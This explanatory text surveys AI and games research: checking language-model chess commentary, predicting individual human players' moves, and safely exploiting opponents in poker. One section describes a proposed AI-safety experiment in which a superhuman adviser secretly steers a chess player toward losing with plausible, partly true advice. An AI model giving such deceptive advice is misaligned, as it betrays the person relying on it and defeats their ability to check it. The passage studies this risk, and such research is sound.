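Hebbar and colleagues developed a system that checks the reasons given in chess commentary. It splits the commentary into small claims, which a language model tests with chess tools, including Stockfish. According to one commentary, moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. The first claim was true, but the other two were false because the queen did not attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

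The researchers asked six language models to explain moves to a club player, using 325 pairs of a position and a move. They also collected the main ideas in expert commentary on 125 of those pairs. The table shows results for the four models that wrote explanations both with and without the chess tools.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
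|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Every model given tools made fewer false claims with them, but the commentary still missed at least two-fifths of what the experts thought important. Gemini's coverage fell because it sometimes used up its allowed tool calls and wrote nothing. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had no tools and made false claims 55.5% of the time.

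Without tools, the models were also poor at detecting bad moves. On a scale where 100 means detecting every bad move with no false alarms, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5. With tools it scored 97.6, largely because it could read Stockfish's evaluations.

These percentages are estimates. Four strong club players checked 50 of the claims. They agreed with 83% to 94% of the system's "false" labels but only 14% to 57% of its "true" labels, so the real error rates may be higher.

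The stronger models rarely put a piece on the wrong square. Without tools, they made most of their mistakes in long variations, where a plausible continuation stopped matching the board after a few moves. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found the same limit in models given extra chess training, which understood the current board better but still lost track of it over longer sequences.

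### Faithful, true and plausible

A plausible explanation sounds right to the reader, while a faithful one gives the factors that produced the choice. An explanation can be true about the game without being faithful. For example, a language model might correctly explain a Stockfish move by pointing to an unguarded bishop, although Stockfish found the move by searching millions of positions. Truth probably matters more to a pupil who wants to play better, but someone deciding whether to trust the program in new positions needs to know what it relies on. The developers found the Tug of War trees useful because they were faithful to the program's reasoning and partly false about the game.

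Researchers test plausibility by asking people or language models to rate the text, but the ratings can be almost unrelated to accuracy. Hebbar and colleagues gave 1,948 commentaries to an existing language-model judge, along with reference commentary and engine analysis. In some of the commentaries that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, at least half of the checked claims were false. The judge rated 96.9% of these as highly relevant, the same share as for all of GPT-5.4's commentary.

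Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the program itself. The most direct test is to change the position so that the stated reason no longer holds, and see whether the program's choice changes. Suppose a program's explanation for 5 Nxe5 is that nothing guarded the bishop on g4. If Black has a knight on c6 instead of having moved a pawn to g6, the capture loses a knight for a pawn. If the program still captures, it was not relying on the stated reason.

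Researchers can sometimes also look inside the program. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) took language models playing games with hidden information and decoded their estimates of the hidden state from their internal activity. The decoded estimates were substantially more accurate than those the models reported in words. A model's report can therefore fail to reflect what it has worked out, even with no intention to mislead.

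*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* tests a different kind of faithfulness: whether a description preserves the engine's strategy well enough for someone else to follow it. A language model writes the description from a small tree containing the engine's best moves and up to three opposing replies at each point. A player then tries to solve the puzzle using the description. The opponent can leave the main line, and the test follows the reply that the player handles worst.

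The researchers tested this on 30 students, with 30 puzzles from a chess manual. The score was the chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play would have averaged 0.722.

| What the student had | Opponent may leave the main line | Opponent stays on the main line |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Language model's description | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Chess manual's description | 0.531 | 0.573 |

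Both descriptions helped. Students did slightly better with the manual when the opponent could leave the main line, and better with the language model's description when the opponent stayed on it, but these differences are small for a group of 30. Since the students could read the description as they played, the scores don't show whether they learned anything lasting.

In a separate test on 100 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model replaced the student. It scored 0.622 with no help, 0.611 when given the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", and 0.813 when given a prose description of the tree. A concept name can sound like an explanation without helping the player decide what to do.

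### An adviser that may want its client to lose

Strong players can check an explanation and catch false claims, but weaker players have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment in which a chess player faces this problem. The player receives advice from a program far stronger than either player. The advice may be meant to help the player win, or secretly meant to make the player lose. The player knows only the odds of each, which are set so that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it.

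An obviously bad suggestion would expose the hostile adviser, so it has to suggest moves that look good and fail later. In the Légal position, it could tell Black to take the queen and truthfully add that a queen is worth far more than a bishop. A friendly adviser would have to persuade Black to leave the queen alone and accept losing a pawn, which sounds like worse advice. Most players could find the checkmate by looking two moves ahead, but they could not find a trap fifteen moves deep.

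Miller and colleagues note that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. Good moves can also look strange, so a friendly adviser may have to choose moves that the player will find convincing, even if better ones exist. A player who judges advice by how plausible it sounds could therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

The proposal is a design for an experiment, meant to help prepare for powerful AI systems that people consult but cannot check. Miller and colleagues suggest letting a friendly and a hostile adviser argue in front of the player, which might expose a trap that neither would mention alone. In chess, the player can more easily check the advice with Stockfish. Hebbar and colleagues' method also depends on having a trusted, stronger checker. Without one, a fluent explanation from a superior player is weak evidence that its advice is good.

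### The gap between saying and doing

Game engines play superbly but don't explain their moves, while language models have often been able to explain a concept but not apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this second problem after the fake villages of Russian legend in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked.

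The study is based on the argument that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. If a model can define a haiku correctly but still write one incorrectly, its correct definition is poor evidence that it can use the concept.

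The paper's headline failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples is on a scale where 1 means pure guessing between two answers, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves the scaled rates in the paper's second experiment for the same reason. Mancoridis and colleagues also argued from examples, not from a measured human score, that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. The gap is still large for writing and editing, where the rates are not scaled this way.

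Similar failures occur in games. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a language agent that had written itself long strategy notes. In one game, it correctly stated that it should choose the move that would leave it able to keep playing after its opponent's best reply, but it did not consistently count the moves it would have left, and it lost 25 to 11. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap. It tested Google's Gemma 2 model on choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The model worked out the right choice in 89% of its written reasoning but could not reliably act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one remedy, which is to have the model write its method as code and let another program run it.

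The models in the Potemkin study date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones. A more recent study of chess, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), estimated Lichess ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, far above most human players. On tactical puzzles, both models avoided a serious mistake on the first move about 82% of the time, but the full line of play they gave in support was free of serious mistakes only 65% and 67% of the time. These models, which already have successors, can apply a great deal of what they say about chess, but their supporting analysis is still much less reliable than their moves.

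Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN, which connects a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero. QUEEN proposes three moves, explains the position after each, and uses a second language model to merge the three explanations into one. Stockfish helps to filter out bad explanations, and QUEEN trains on the rest. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster.

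QUEEN's grasp of chess concepts lagged behind. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using concepts correctly and gave its own 3.61. The judge may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that the weakness is real. The filter compares the moves in an explanation, so a false statement about a pin or a fork can get through and enter the next round of training. Fluency was an even poorer guide to chess ability, as an older chess model, C1-4B, scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency but lost all 32 of its games.

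Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN was copying Leela's moves and then making up reasons for them. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This makes plain copying unlikely, but the reasons QUEEN gives could still differ from what determined its moves. A better test would be to change the features its explanations mention and check whether its moves change too.

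## Predicting how a particular person will play

To find where an opponent is weak, a program has to predict what that opponent will play, including the bad moves. The opponent's rating is a good start, because players of similar strength make many of the same choices. The opponent's past games can improve the prediction further. Since 2020, the share of human chess moves that a program predicts correctly has risen from about 52% to 57%. However, even a correct prediction of a blunder may not show why the player made it.

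### Why an engine predicts people badly

Stockfish looks for the best move, and people often play it too, since many positions offer an obvious recapture or only one way out of check. Stockfish is less useful for predicting people's mistakes. According to *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026), its weaker settings add random amounts to the scores of its top candidate moves, and the amounts are larger at lower levels. A weakened engine may therefore miss something simple and then find a defence that no beginner would see. Human mistakes are less random. Beginners, for example, tend to overlook threats from far across the board.

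An engine set to a person's strength doesn't make the same mistakes as that person. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, limited Stockfish to each player's rating and found that it chose the human's move only 24% to 40% of the time. Maia Chess' *maia v1* reports that very strong Stockfish predicts human moves best, and that very weak Stockfish does better than a moderate version.

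### From a position and two ratings to a probability for every move

The alternative is to train a neural network on human games to predict the move the person actually played, however bad it was. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents one such network, Maia-3. It was trained on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The researchers sampled the games so that all skill levels counted equally.

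For each of the 64 squares, the network receives 12 numbers showing which piece, if any, stands there, and the same information for the previous seven positions. It also receives two lists of 128 numbers for each square, one for each player's rating. The network learns one list for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for ratings in between. For a player rated 1500, the mix is 70% of the list for 0 and 30% of the list for 5000.

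The network's output is a score for each pair of starting square and destination square. A standard formula turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a move = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all legal moves)

If there were only three legal moves, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the move the human played. A blunder common among players rated 1200 therefore gets a high probability at 1200 and a lower one at 2000 in the same position.

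### From Maia to Chessbook-1

The first Maia, from 2020, was a set of nine networks, each trained on players near one rating from 1100 to 1900. To predict the moves of someone rated 1480, a researcher had to pick the network with the nearest rating. Maia-2 replaced the set with a single network that takes the player's rating as an input, grouped into 11 bands. *Maia-2* (2024) evaluated this network on coherence as well as accuracy. A coherent model's predictions change sensibly with rating. For example, it wouldn't predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 will find a tactic but players rated 1400 will miss it.

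Allie predicts the next move in a chess game from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Carlson (2026) explains in *Matilda* that Allie also predicts how long a person would think, and that one version searches longer in positions where people think longer.

Maia-3 again takes the board position as input, along with some of the game's history. It also has a component that learns how squares relate in chess, such as which ones are a rook's move apart. With 79 million parameters, it outperformed an Allie model with 355 million.

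Earlier moves in the game seem to help prediction a great deal. *Otter* (2026) reports a gain of 5.24 percentage points from adding the last 20 moves to a model that saw only the current position. Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial gain from adding seven earlier positions, but no significant gain from adding more. One likely reason is that people follow plans, and their last few moves help to reveal the plan.

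The two newest models in the line are Allie 2.0, which has 5.6 billion parameters, and Chessbook-1, which Marcus released in October 2026. Chessbook-1 was trained on games of every speed, including moves made in the last seconds on the clock, and it predicts thinking time as well as moves.

The table gives move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played. The first test set has 884,049 positions from 2022 and comes from Allie's developers. The second has 28,000 positions from September 2026 and comes from Marcus.

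| Model | Lichess blitz, 2022 | Lichess blitz, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | – |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 50% |
| Allie | 55.7% (55.9% with search) | – |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| Allie 2.0 | – | 57.5% |
| Chessbook-1 | – | 57.3% |

The columns use different positions, so scores can't be compared directly between them. Marcus also built one of the competitors, Chessbook-1, and designed the second test. But Chessbook-1 has no lead in accuracy on that test, and Marcus reports that Allie 2.0 is about a point ahead in most rating bands on random positions from all speeds of game. Marcus therefore probably didn't rig the result.

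Accuracy varies more with players' ratings than between the three newest models. In the September 2026 blitz games, all three predicted 47% to 49% of the moves of players rated 600 to 1000, and about 63% of the moves of players rated above 2600. The models are least accurate for beginners, who have the most to gain from good advice.

Maia-3 also becomes less reliable among the very best players. Its training data include no more games from all players above 2600 than from a single 100-point band lower down. To improve its predictions, Carlson had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and trained a small network called Matilda to adjust their probabilities. For players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. An engine's calculations can therefore help predict people who calculate well, even though an engine is a poor model of a person.

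### Recognising a player without a name

Researchers can test whether a program can detect differences between players of the same strength by giving it anonymous games and asking who played them.

*Fingerprinting Chess Players by Their Move Timings* (Healey, 2026) describes a small system that identifies players from their games. It turns each move into a row of numbers describing the move, the board and the clock. A neural network then reduces each game's rows to a single list of 128 numbers. Trained on games by 3,952 people, the network learned to give similar lists to games by the same person. The average of the lists from 20 of a player's games serves as that player's fingerprint. To identify an unknown player, the system averages the lists from 20 of their games and looks for the nearest fingerprint.

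Healey tested it on 1,490 titled players who were not in the training data. It identified 75.5% of them using both moves and clock times, 51.5% using moves alone, and 34.1% using clock times alone. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The fingerprints came from earlier games than the test games. When Healey mixed the dates at random, the system looked much better than it was (90% instead of 73% in one comparison), because games from the same evening may share an opening or a mood.

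*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% accuracy in picking a player out of 1,100 from about 20 games. Its task was easier because the candidates ranged from beginners to masters and the network had already trained on other games by the same people.

The habits that identify a player may have little to do with that player's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who always plays the same unusual opening is easy to recognise, even if that opening never causes a loss. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) therefore tested recognition both on whole games and on only the moves from move 15 onwards.

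### How many games it takes to model one person

Predicting a particular person's moves is harder than identifying who played a set of games. The original method retrained Maia on the person's games. This improved predictions only with about 5,000 games, and with 1,000 it made them worse than ordinary Maia's. Tang and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games would take around 1,000 hours to play, and that less than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

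Their own system, Maia4All, first retrains Maia-2 on frequent players at every level and gives each of them a personal list of numbers. A second network then identifies which of these players a newcomer most resembles, and a blend of their lists becomes the newcomer's starting list. Training on the newcomer's games changes only that list. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a related method that learned a personal list for each of 47,864 chess players and used the lists both to recognise people and to generate moves in their style.

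With 20 games per person, Maia4All correctly predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. With 500 games it reached 53.7%. So most of the gain comes from the first 20 games, but the total gain is only about two moves in every hundred.

Some of that gain may come from estimating a player's strength better rather than from capturing their style. Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 in the same band, so a personal list can help just by indicating that someone is much stronger than 2000. Carlson tried to separate the two effects by adding personal lists to a model based on Maia-3, which takes exact ratings. For new players, the lists made predictions worse after 10 moves and began to help after about 60, or roughly two games.

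The benefit was small and came mostly in the opening. It was larger for weaker players, probably because they choose from a wider range of moves. Knowing the player changed the model's probabilities but hardly ever its first choice, and Carlson interprets style as a preference among reasonable moves. Finding a player's weaknesses also requires information about their unreasonable moves, and a personal model that has mainly learned their favourite openings won't help much with that.

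### A better score can mean a worse picture of mistakes

No model can reach 100% accuracy, because the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days. *UniMaia* (2026) notes that tests commonly leave out the opening, where players repeat memorised moves, and moves made under severe time pressure. Excluding these hard-to-interpret moves makes comparisons between models cleaner, but it also discards many of the blunders people make when short of time.

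Even on the remaining moves, the more accurate model can be less useful. Suppose a club player reaches 100 positions, and in 20 of them a tempting capture loses a piece to a fork. The player makes the capture in 12 of those 20. In all 20, model A ranks the safe move first and model B ranks the capture first.

| Positions | Matched by A | Matched by B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 without the fork | 50 | 44 |
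| 12 where the player falls for it | 0 | 12 |
| 8 where the player avoids it | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 56 |

Model A is more accurate, but it misses all 12 blunders. A coach who relied on it would think this player had no trouble with forks.

A second measure, the probability a model gives to the move the player made, works better here. Suppose that in the 20 fork positions, A gives the capture 5% and the safe move 95%, while B gives them 60% and 40%. The usual average multiplies the 20 probabilities and takes the 20th root, so a confident wrong prediction lowers the score sharply. A scores 16% and B scores 51%. B's probabilities also match how often the player falls for the fork.

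In Marcus's blitz test, the three newest models scored between 27.3% and 27.9% on this measure. Tang and colleagues report its inverse, called perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia4All lowered perplexity from 4.53 to 4.30 with 20 games per person.

Blunders are a small share of moves, so a model can predict them poorly and still have a good overall average. It would be better to score the model separately on every position where a given mistake was possible, including those where the player avoided it. Without those positions, a model that predicts blunders everywhere would look perfect.

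Strength calibration tests whether a model set to a certain rating gets the results that people with that rating get. A model can predict moves well and still fail this test. If 60% of players at some level find a safe move and the model always plays the move it rates most likely, it will play the safe move every time and be too strong. Choosing moves at random according to their probabilities corrects this, but it can produce strange blunders. In Marcus's example, a model that gives such blunders a 5% probability would make about two of them in a 40-move game. Marcus grades Chessbook-1 at 81 out of 100 for matching human strength, Maia-3 at 56 and Allie 2.0 at 48. The grading scale is Marcus's own, so these grades call for more caution than the accuracy figures.

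A fourth measure is consistency of style, which compares the overall mix of a model's moves with the player's mix. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, applied it to 16 chess champions. They placed each move on a two-dimensional map, using the board before and after it, and divided the map into 225 cells. If P and Q are the shares of the player's and the model's moves in each cell, and M is the average of the two, then

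divergence = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where D(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all cells. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no cell in common.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues adapted Maia-2 to each champion and then added a short search. The search cut average accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3% but brought the style closer to the champions', with divergence falling from 0.141 to 0.101. They see this as a sign that accuracy misses part of style, though they warn that the search and the map may simply have smoothed out differences.

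The warning deserves some weight. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by at most 0.069, while the two most similar champions differed by 0.101. The average distance between the improved models and the champions they imitate was also 0.101. The measure also doesn't account for the position each move came from, so a model could score well by attacking as often as Mikhail Tal did, but in the wrong positions.

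### One blunder with two causes

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same rating and reach the same endgame with White. The white king stands on g1 behind its three pawns, and a rook on a1 guards the first rank. Each takes a pawn on a7 with the rook. Black's rook then moves from d8 to d1 and gives checkmate.

Ana has never learned that a king behind its own pawns is in danger when nothing guards the first rank. Ben knows this well, but he planned the capture two moves earlier, when a white bishop on f3 still covered d1, and didn't check again after the players exchanged bishops. Ana needs to see several examples of this checkmate and learn to give the king an escape square. Ben would solve those examples easily and gain nothing from them. He needs to learn to recheck a plan after every exchange.

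A model could predict both blunders perfectly without distinguishing Ana from Ben. Maia-2, given the same position and ratings, produces the same probabilities for both. Maia-3 also receives the earlier positions, so the exchange of bishops could affect its prediction, but it still outputs only a probability for each move. Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1 take the clock into account. An instant capture would be only a hint that Ben was following an old plan, because Ana might also capture at once if she saw no danger.

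With enough games, a personal model might learn that Ana makes mistakes whenever the first rank is unguarded, while Ben makes them only when a guard has recently disappeared. Knowing this would be very useful to a teacher. But the difference would be hard to find in the model's list of numbers, and none of these models outputs it.

Looking inside the network may help show why it predicts a mistake. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies how Maia-2 simulates players of different skill levels, and Monroe and colleagues found internal features in Maia-3 that respond to forks, pins and other chess ideas. But the causes of the network's prediction may differ from the player's reasons for the move.

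Carlson's experiments come closest to separating the causes of players' moves, though only for groups of players. Maia-3 has learned which moves people tend to play but does no search, so it sometimes predicts a natural-looking move that fails to a tactic. Players rated above 3000 avoided such moves 83% of the time. Stockfish's evaluations improved the predictions most in positions where these players avoided the failing move and played the engine's best move. In Go, search results improved predictions for professionals but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. These results suggest that the best players avoid such mistakes by calculating, not only by recognising patterns.

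For Ana and Ben, a simple exercise would be more informative. Each would be shown the final position, with no clock and no earlier moves, and asked whether it is safe to take the pawn. Ben would probably see the checkmate, and Ana probably wouldn't. A program that had found the cause of each blunder should be able to predict those answers. Tang and colleagues point out that Maia-2 could model how individuals solve puzzles, since it needs only a single position, but they tested their own predictions on moves from ordinary games.

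## Adapting to the other player

A program benefits from predictions about an opponent only if it changes its own play in response. Doing so can improve its results considerably, but it also makes the program easier to beat if the prediction is wrong. Some of the strongest poker programs have avoided this risk by not adapting to individual opponents.

### What an opponent's habit is worth

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses each move with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent, because every move the opponent makes is equally likely to win, tie or lose. One player's gain is the other's loss, so no strategy can guarantee more than 0. The equal mix is therefore an equilibrium strategy, and a player can use it without an opponent model (an estimate of what this particular opponent will do).

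Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equal mix still earns 0 points a round on average. Always playing paper is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against this opponent. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, which earns an average of 0.25 points a round. But if the opponent notices and switches to playing only scissors, always playing paper loses every round.

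Paper is therefore a good bet only if the player is fairly sure of the opponent's habit. If the chance that the opponent has already switched to scissors is *q*, paper averages 0.25(1 − *q*) − *q* points, which is above zero only when *q* is below 20%.

The first large-scale measurements of how people play rock-paper-scissors, covered in MIT Technology Review's *How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2014), showed a habit that opponents can exploit. Programs written for the game have habits too. According to the forum post *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, the best programs won close to 80% of their matches against other programs. A program that chose each move at random with equal probability would win only about as many matches as it lost.

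Researchers call the risk in a strategy its exploitability:

exploitability = value of the game − average score against the most damaging opponent

The equal mix has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. A player who wants to take advantage of an opponent's habit usually has to accept some exploitability, so the practical problem is to gain as much as possible for the risk.

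### Limiting the risk in poker

McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed setting a limit on exploitability and choosing the most profitable strategy within it, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. This took too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found a way to do something similar in poker, which they called a restricted Nash response.

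The method starts with a model of the opponent and a number *p* for how far to trust it. It then computes an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who must follow the model in a share *p* of hands but can play anything in the rest. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and the best response to the model when *p* is 1. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75% of hands as the old one did.

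Applied to the player who favours rock, with *p* at 75%, the method gives a strategy of two-thirds paper, one-third rock and no scissors.

| Strategy | Points per round if the model is right | Points per round against the most damaging opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy drops scissors, which does worst against someone who likes rock, and keeps some rock as protection against a switch to scissors. It earns 0.17, two-thirds of the maximum profit, at a third of the risk. A player could earn the same amount by using the equal mix in a third of rounds and choosing paper in the rest, but the possible loss would be twice as large. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability as the middle one earns more against the model.

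They tested the method in a two-player form of Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. One opponent, A60, was a failed earlier experiment with glaring weaknesses. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
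| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |

The best response won a great deal from A60 and lost heavily to every other opponent. The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and roughly broke even against the others, which included the near-equilibrium program itself. The near-equilibrium program was still the better choice against an unknown opponent.

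Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that switched among four prepared strategies during a match of 1,000 hands. Against two programs it had no model of, the player won more than the near-equilibrium program did when its four strategies were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses.

Collecting enough data about a person would be difficult. The researchers typically built each model from 5 million hands, though 1 million gave reasonable results. At 100 hands an hour, a person would need 10,000 hours to play even 1 million.

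### Betting only what the opponent has given away

Another approach avoids the risk altogether in some games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains the method, which Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2015 after first conjecturing that no such method was possible. The program keeps a running total of the opponent's gifts, which are mistakes that lose the opponent points even against an equilibrium strategy. It plays the best response only when the most it could lose is no greater than that total, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy.

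Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the equal mix. But suppose a player could forfeit a round and lose a point. After an opponent forfeits once, the program can risk that point by playing paper for one round and still average at least 0 overall.

The 2015 method needs an exact equilibrium strategy. Nobody can compute one for no-limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points with two players. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee instead that their program never does worse on average than its approximate strategy would against its most damaging opponent.

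An opponent can also fake a habit, for example by playing rock until the program starts choosing paper. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) warns that existing methods are often vulnerable to such deception and to errors in the program's model of its opponent. It also argues that the traditional idea of safety can be too strict, since in large games even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone has weaknesses.

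### What the strongest poker programs did

Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, was designed to play as close to equilibrium as possible. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the general approach of computing an approximate solution for the whole game and then improving it for particular parts. These parts can't be solved separately, because the best play in one may depend on what the players would have done in others.

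Beating people is weak evidence that a program has identified their weaknesses. In poker, an equilibrium strategy can win a lot because many human mistakes, such as calling with hopeless hands, lose money to it even if the program never identifies them. In the 2007 experiments, the near-equilibrium program beat all seven opponents without a model of any of them.

Opponent modelling has had less success. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls its effectiveness in games with hidden information "quite limited" so far. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a newer system that learns to adapt, but its test game has only 936 distinguishable situations, few enough for researchers to compute exact best responses. Such a game is useful for measuring progress but is much simpler than the poker people play.

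### A strong engine with a weak partner

Adapting can also mean helping a weaker partner. A strong engine may choose a move that wins only with a difficult continuation, which a weaker partner who takes over will probably miss. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* by putting a strong and a weak chess program on the same side.

They used two formats. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand and brain, a variant popular with human players, the stronger partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weaker one (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

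The weak partner was the original Maia network for players rated 1100. The usual strong partner was a small version of Leela Chess Zero, still rated around 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela:

- Tree looks ahead using only Maia's move probabilities and evaluations, so it plans for the moves a weak player is likely to make.
- Expector has a copy of the weak partner's program. In the tag-team format, it considers every result of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the best average winning chances.
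- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

Each alternative then joined Maia and played against a team of Leela and another Maia. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
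| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The last column uses the tag-team versions of Expector and Attuned. Tree lost almost every ordinary game to Leela but was a better partner for Maia than Leela was. Weakness alone does not explain this, since a second Maia was a terrible partner. The successful programs gave up some playing strength but gained more by taking the weak players into account.

In the tag-team games, Expector was slightly less accurate than Leela. Each of its moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But Expector's Maia teammate lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's, which more than made up for the difference.

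Much of that difference came from setting traps for the other team's Maia. Expector scored 62.5% when Hamade and colleagues changed it to only set traps, and 57.0% when it only helped its partner. In hand and brain, Tree's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse than those Maia would have played alone, and Tree won partly by provoking mistakes from the other side. A good team result therefore does not prove that the strong player helped the weak one.

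### What happens when the partner changes

The programs adapted to the partner they were designed for, and some did badly with a different one. In the tag-team format, the version of Tree designed for the 1100-rated Maia scored 41.5% when its partner was the 1900-rated Maia. Every program designed for the stronger Maia still beat Leela when its partner was the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that programs designed for the weaker Maia take more risks to set traps and lose when the stronger Maia on the other team avoids them.

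Playing style mattered as well as strength. The researchers replaced the weak player, the 1100-rated Maia, with a version of Stockfish weakened to play about as well. Expector's score fell from 66.5% to 44% when it still expected Maia's moves, but rose to 55% when it used a model of the weakened Stockfish instead.

Models of individual people gave more encouraging results. The researchers took 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one Lichess player, and gave Expector only the ordinary Maia nearest to that player's rating. Expector's median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23. In a smaller test on two other players, giving Expector an exact copy of the personal model raised its score from 57% to 68% for one player and from 53% to 66.5% for the other.

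These gains are much larger than those from personal models of real people, which have correctly predicted two more moves in every hundred. But Expector's partner in this experiment was a program, and Expector had a perfect copy of it. No system has a perfect copy of a human partner, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players for later work.

### Predicting the other player and acting on it

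Expector uses its predictions every time it chooses a move, but a language model may predict another player correctly and then fail to use the prediction. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to change one's own behaviour to suit that agent.

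They measure the literal kind by comparing predicted actions with actual ones. For the functional kind, they use regret, the reward a player misses by not responding in the best possible way:

regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best response − reward received)

The main experiment used the simplest possible opponent, which played the same move in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The best response earns 1 point a round and the equal mix averages 0, so the equal mix has a regret of 1 per round on average. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that counts the opponent's past moves and learns which replies earn points.

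| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if the player had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
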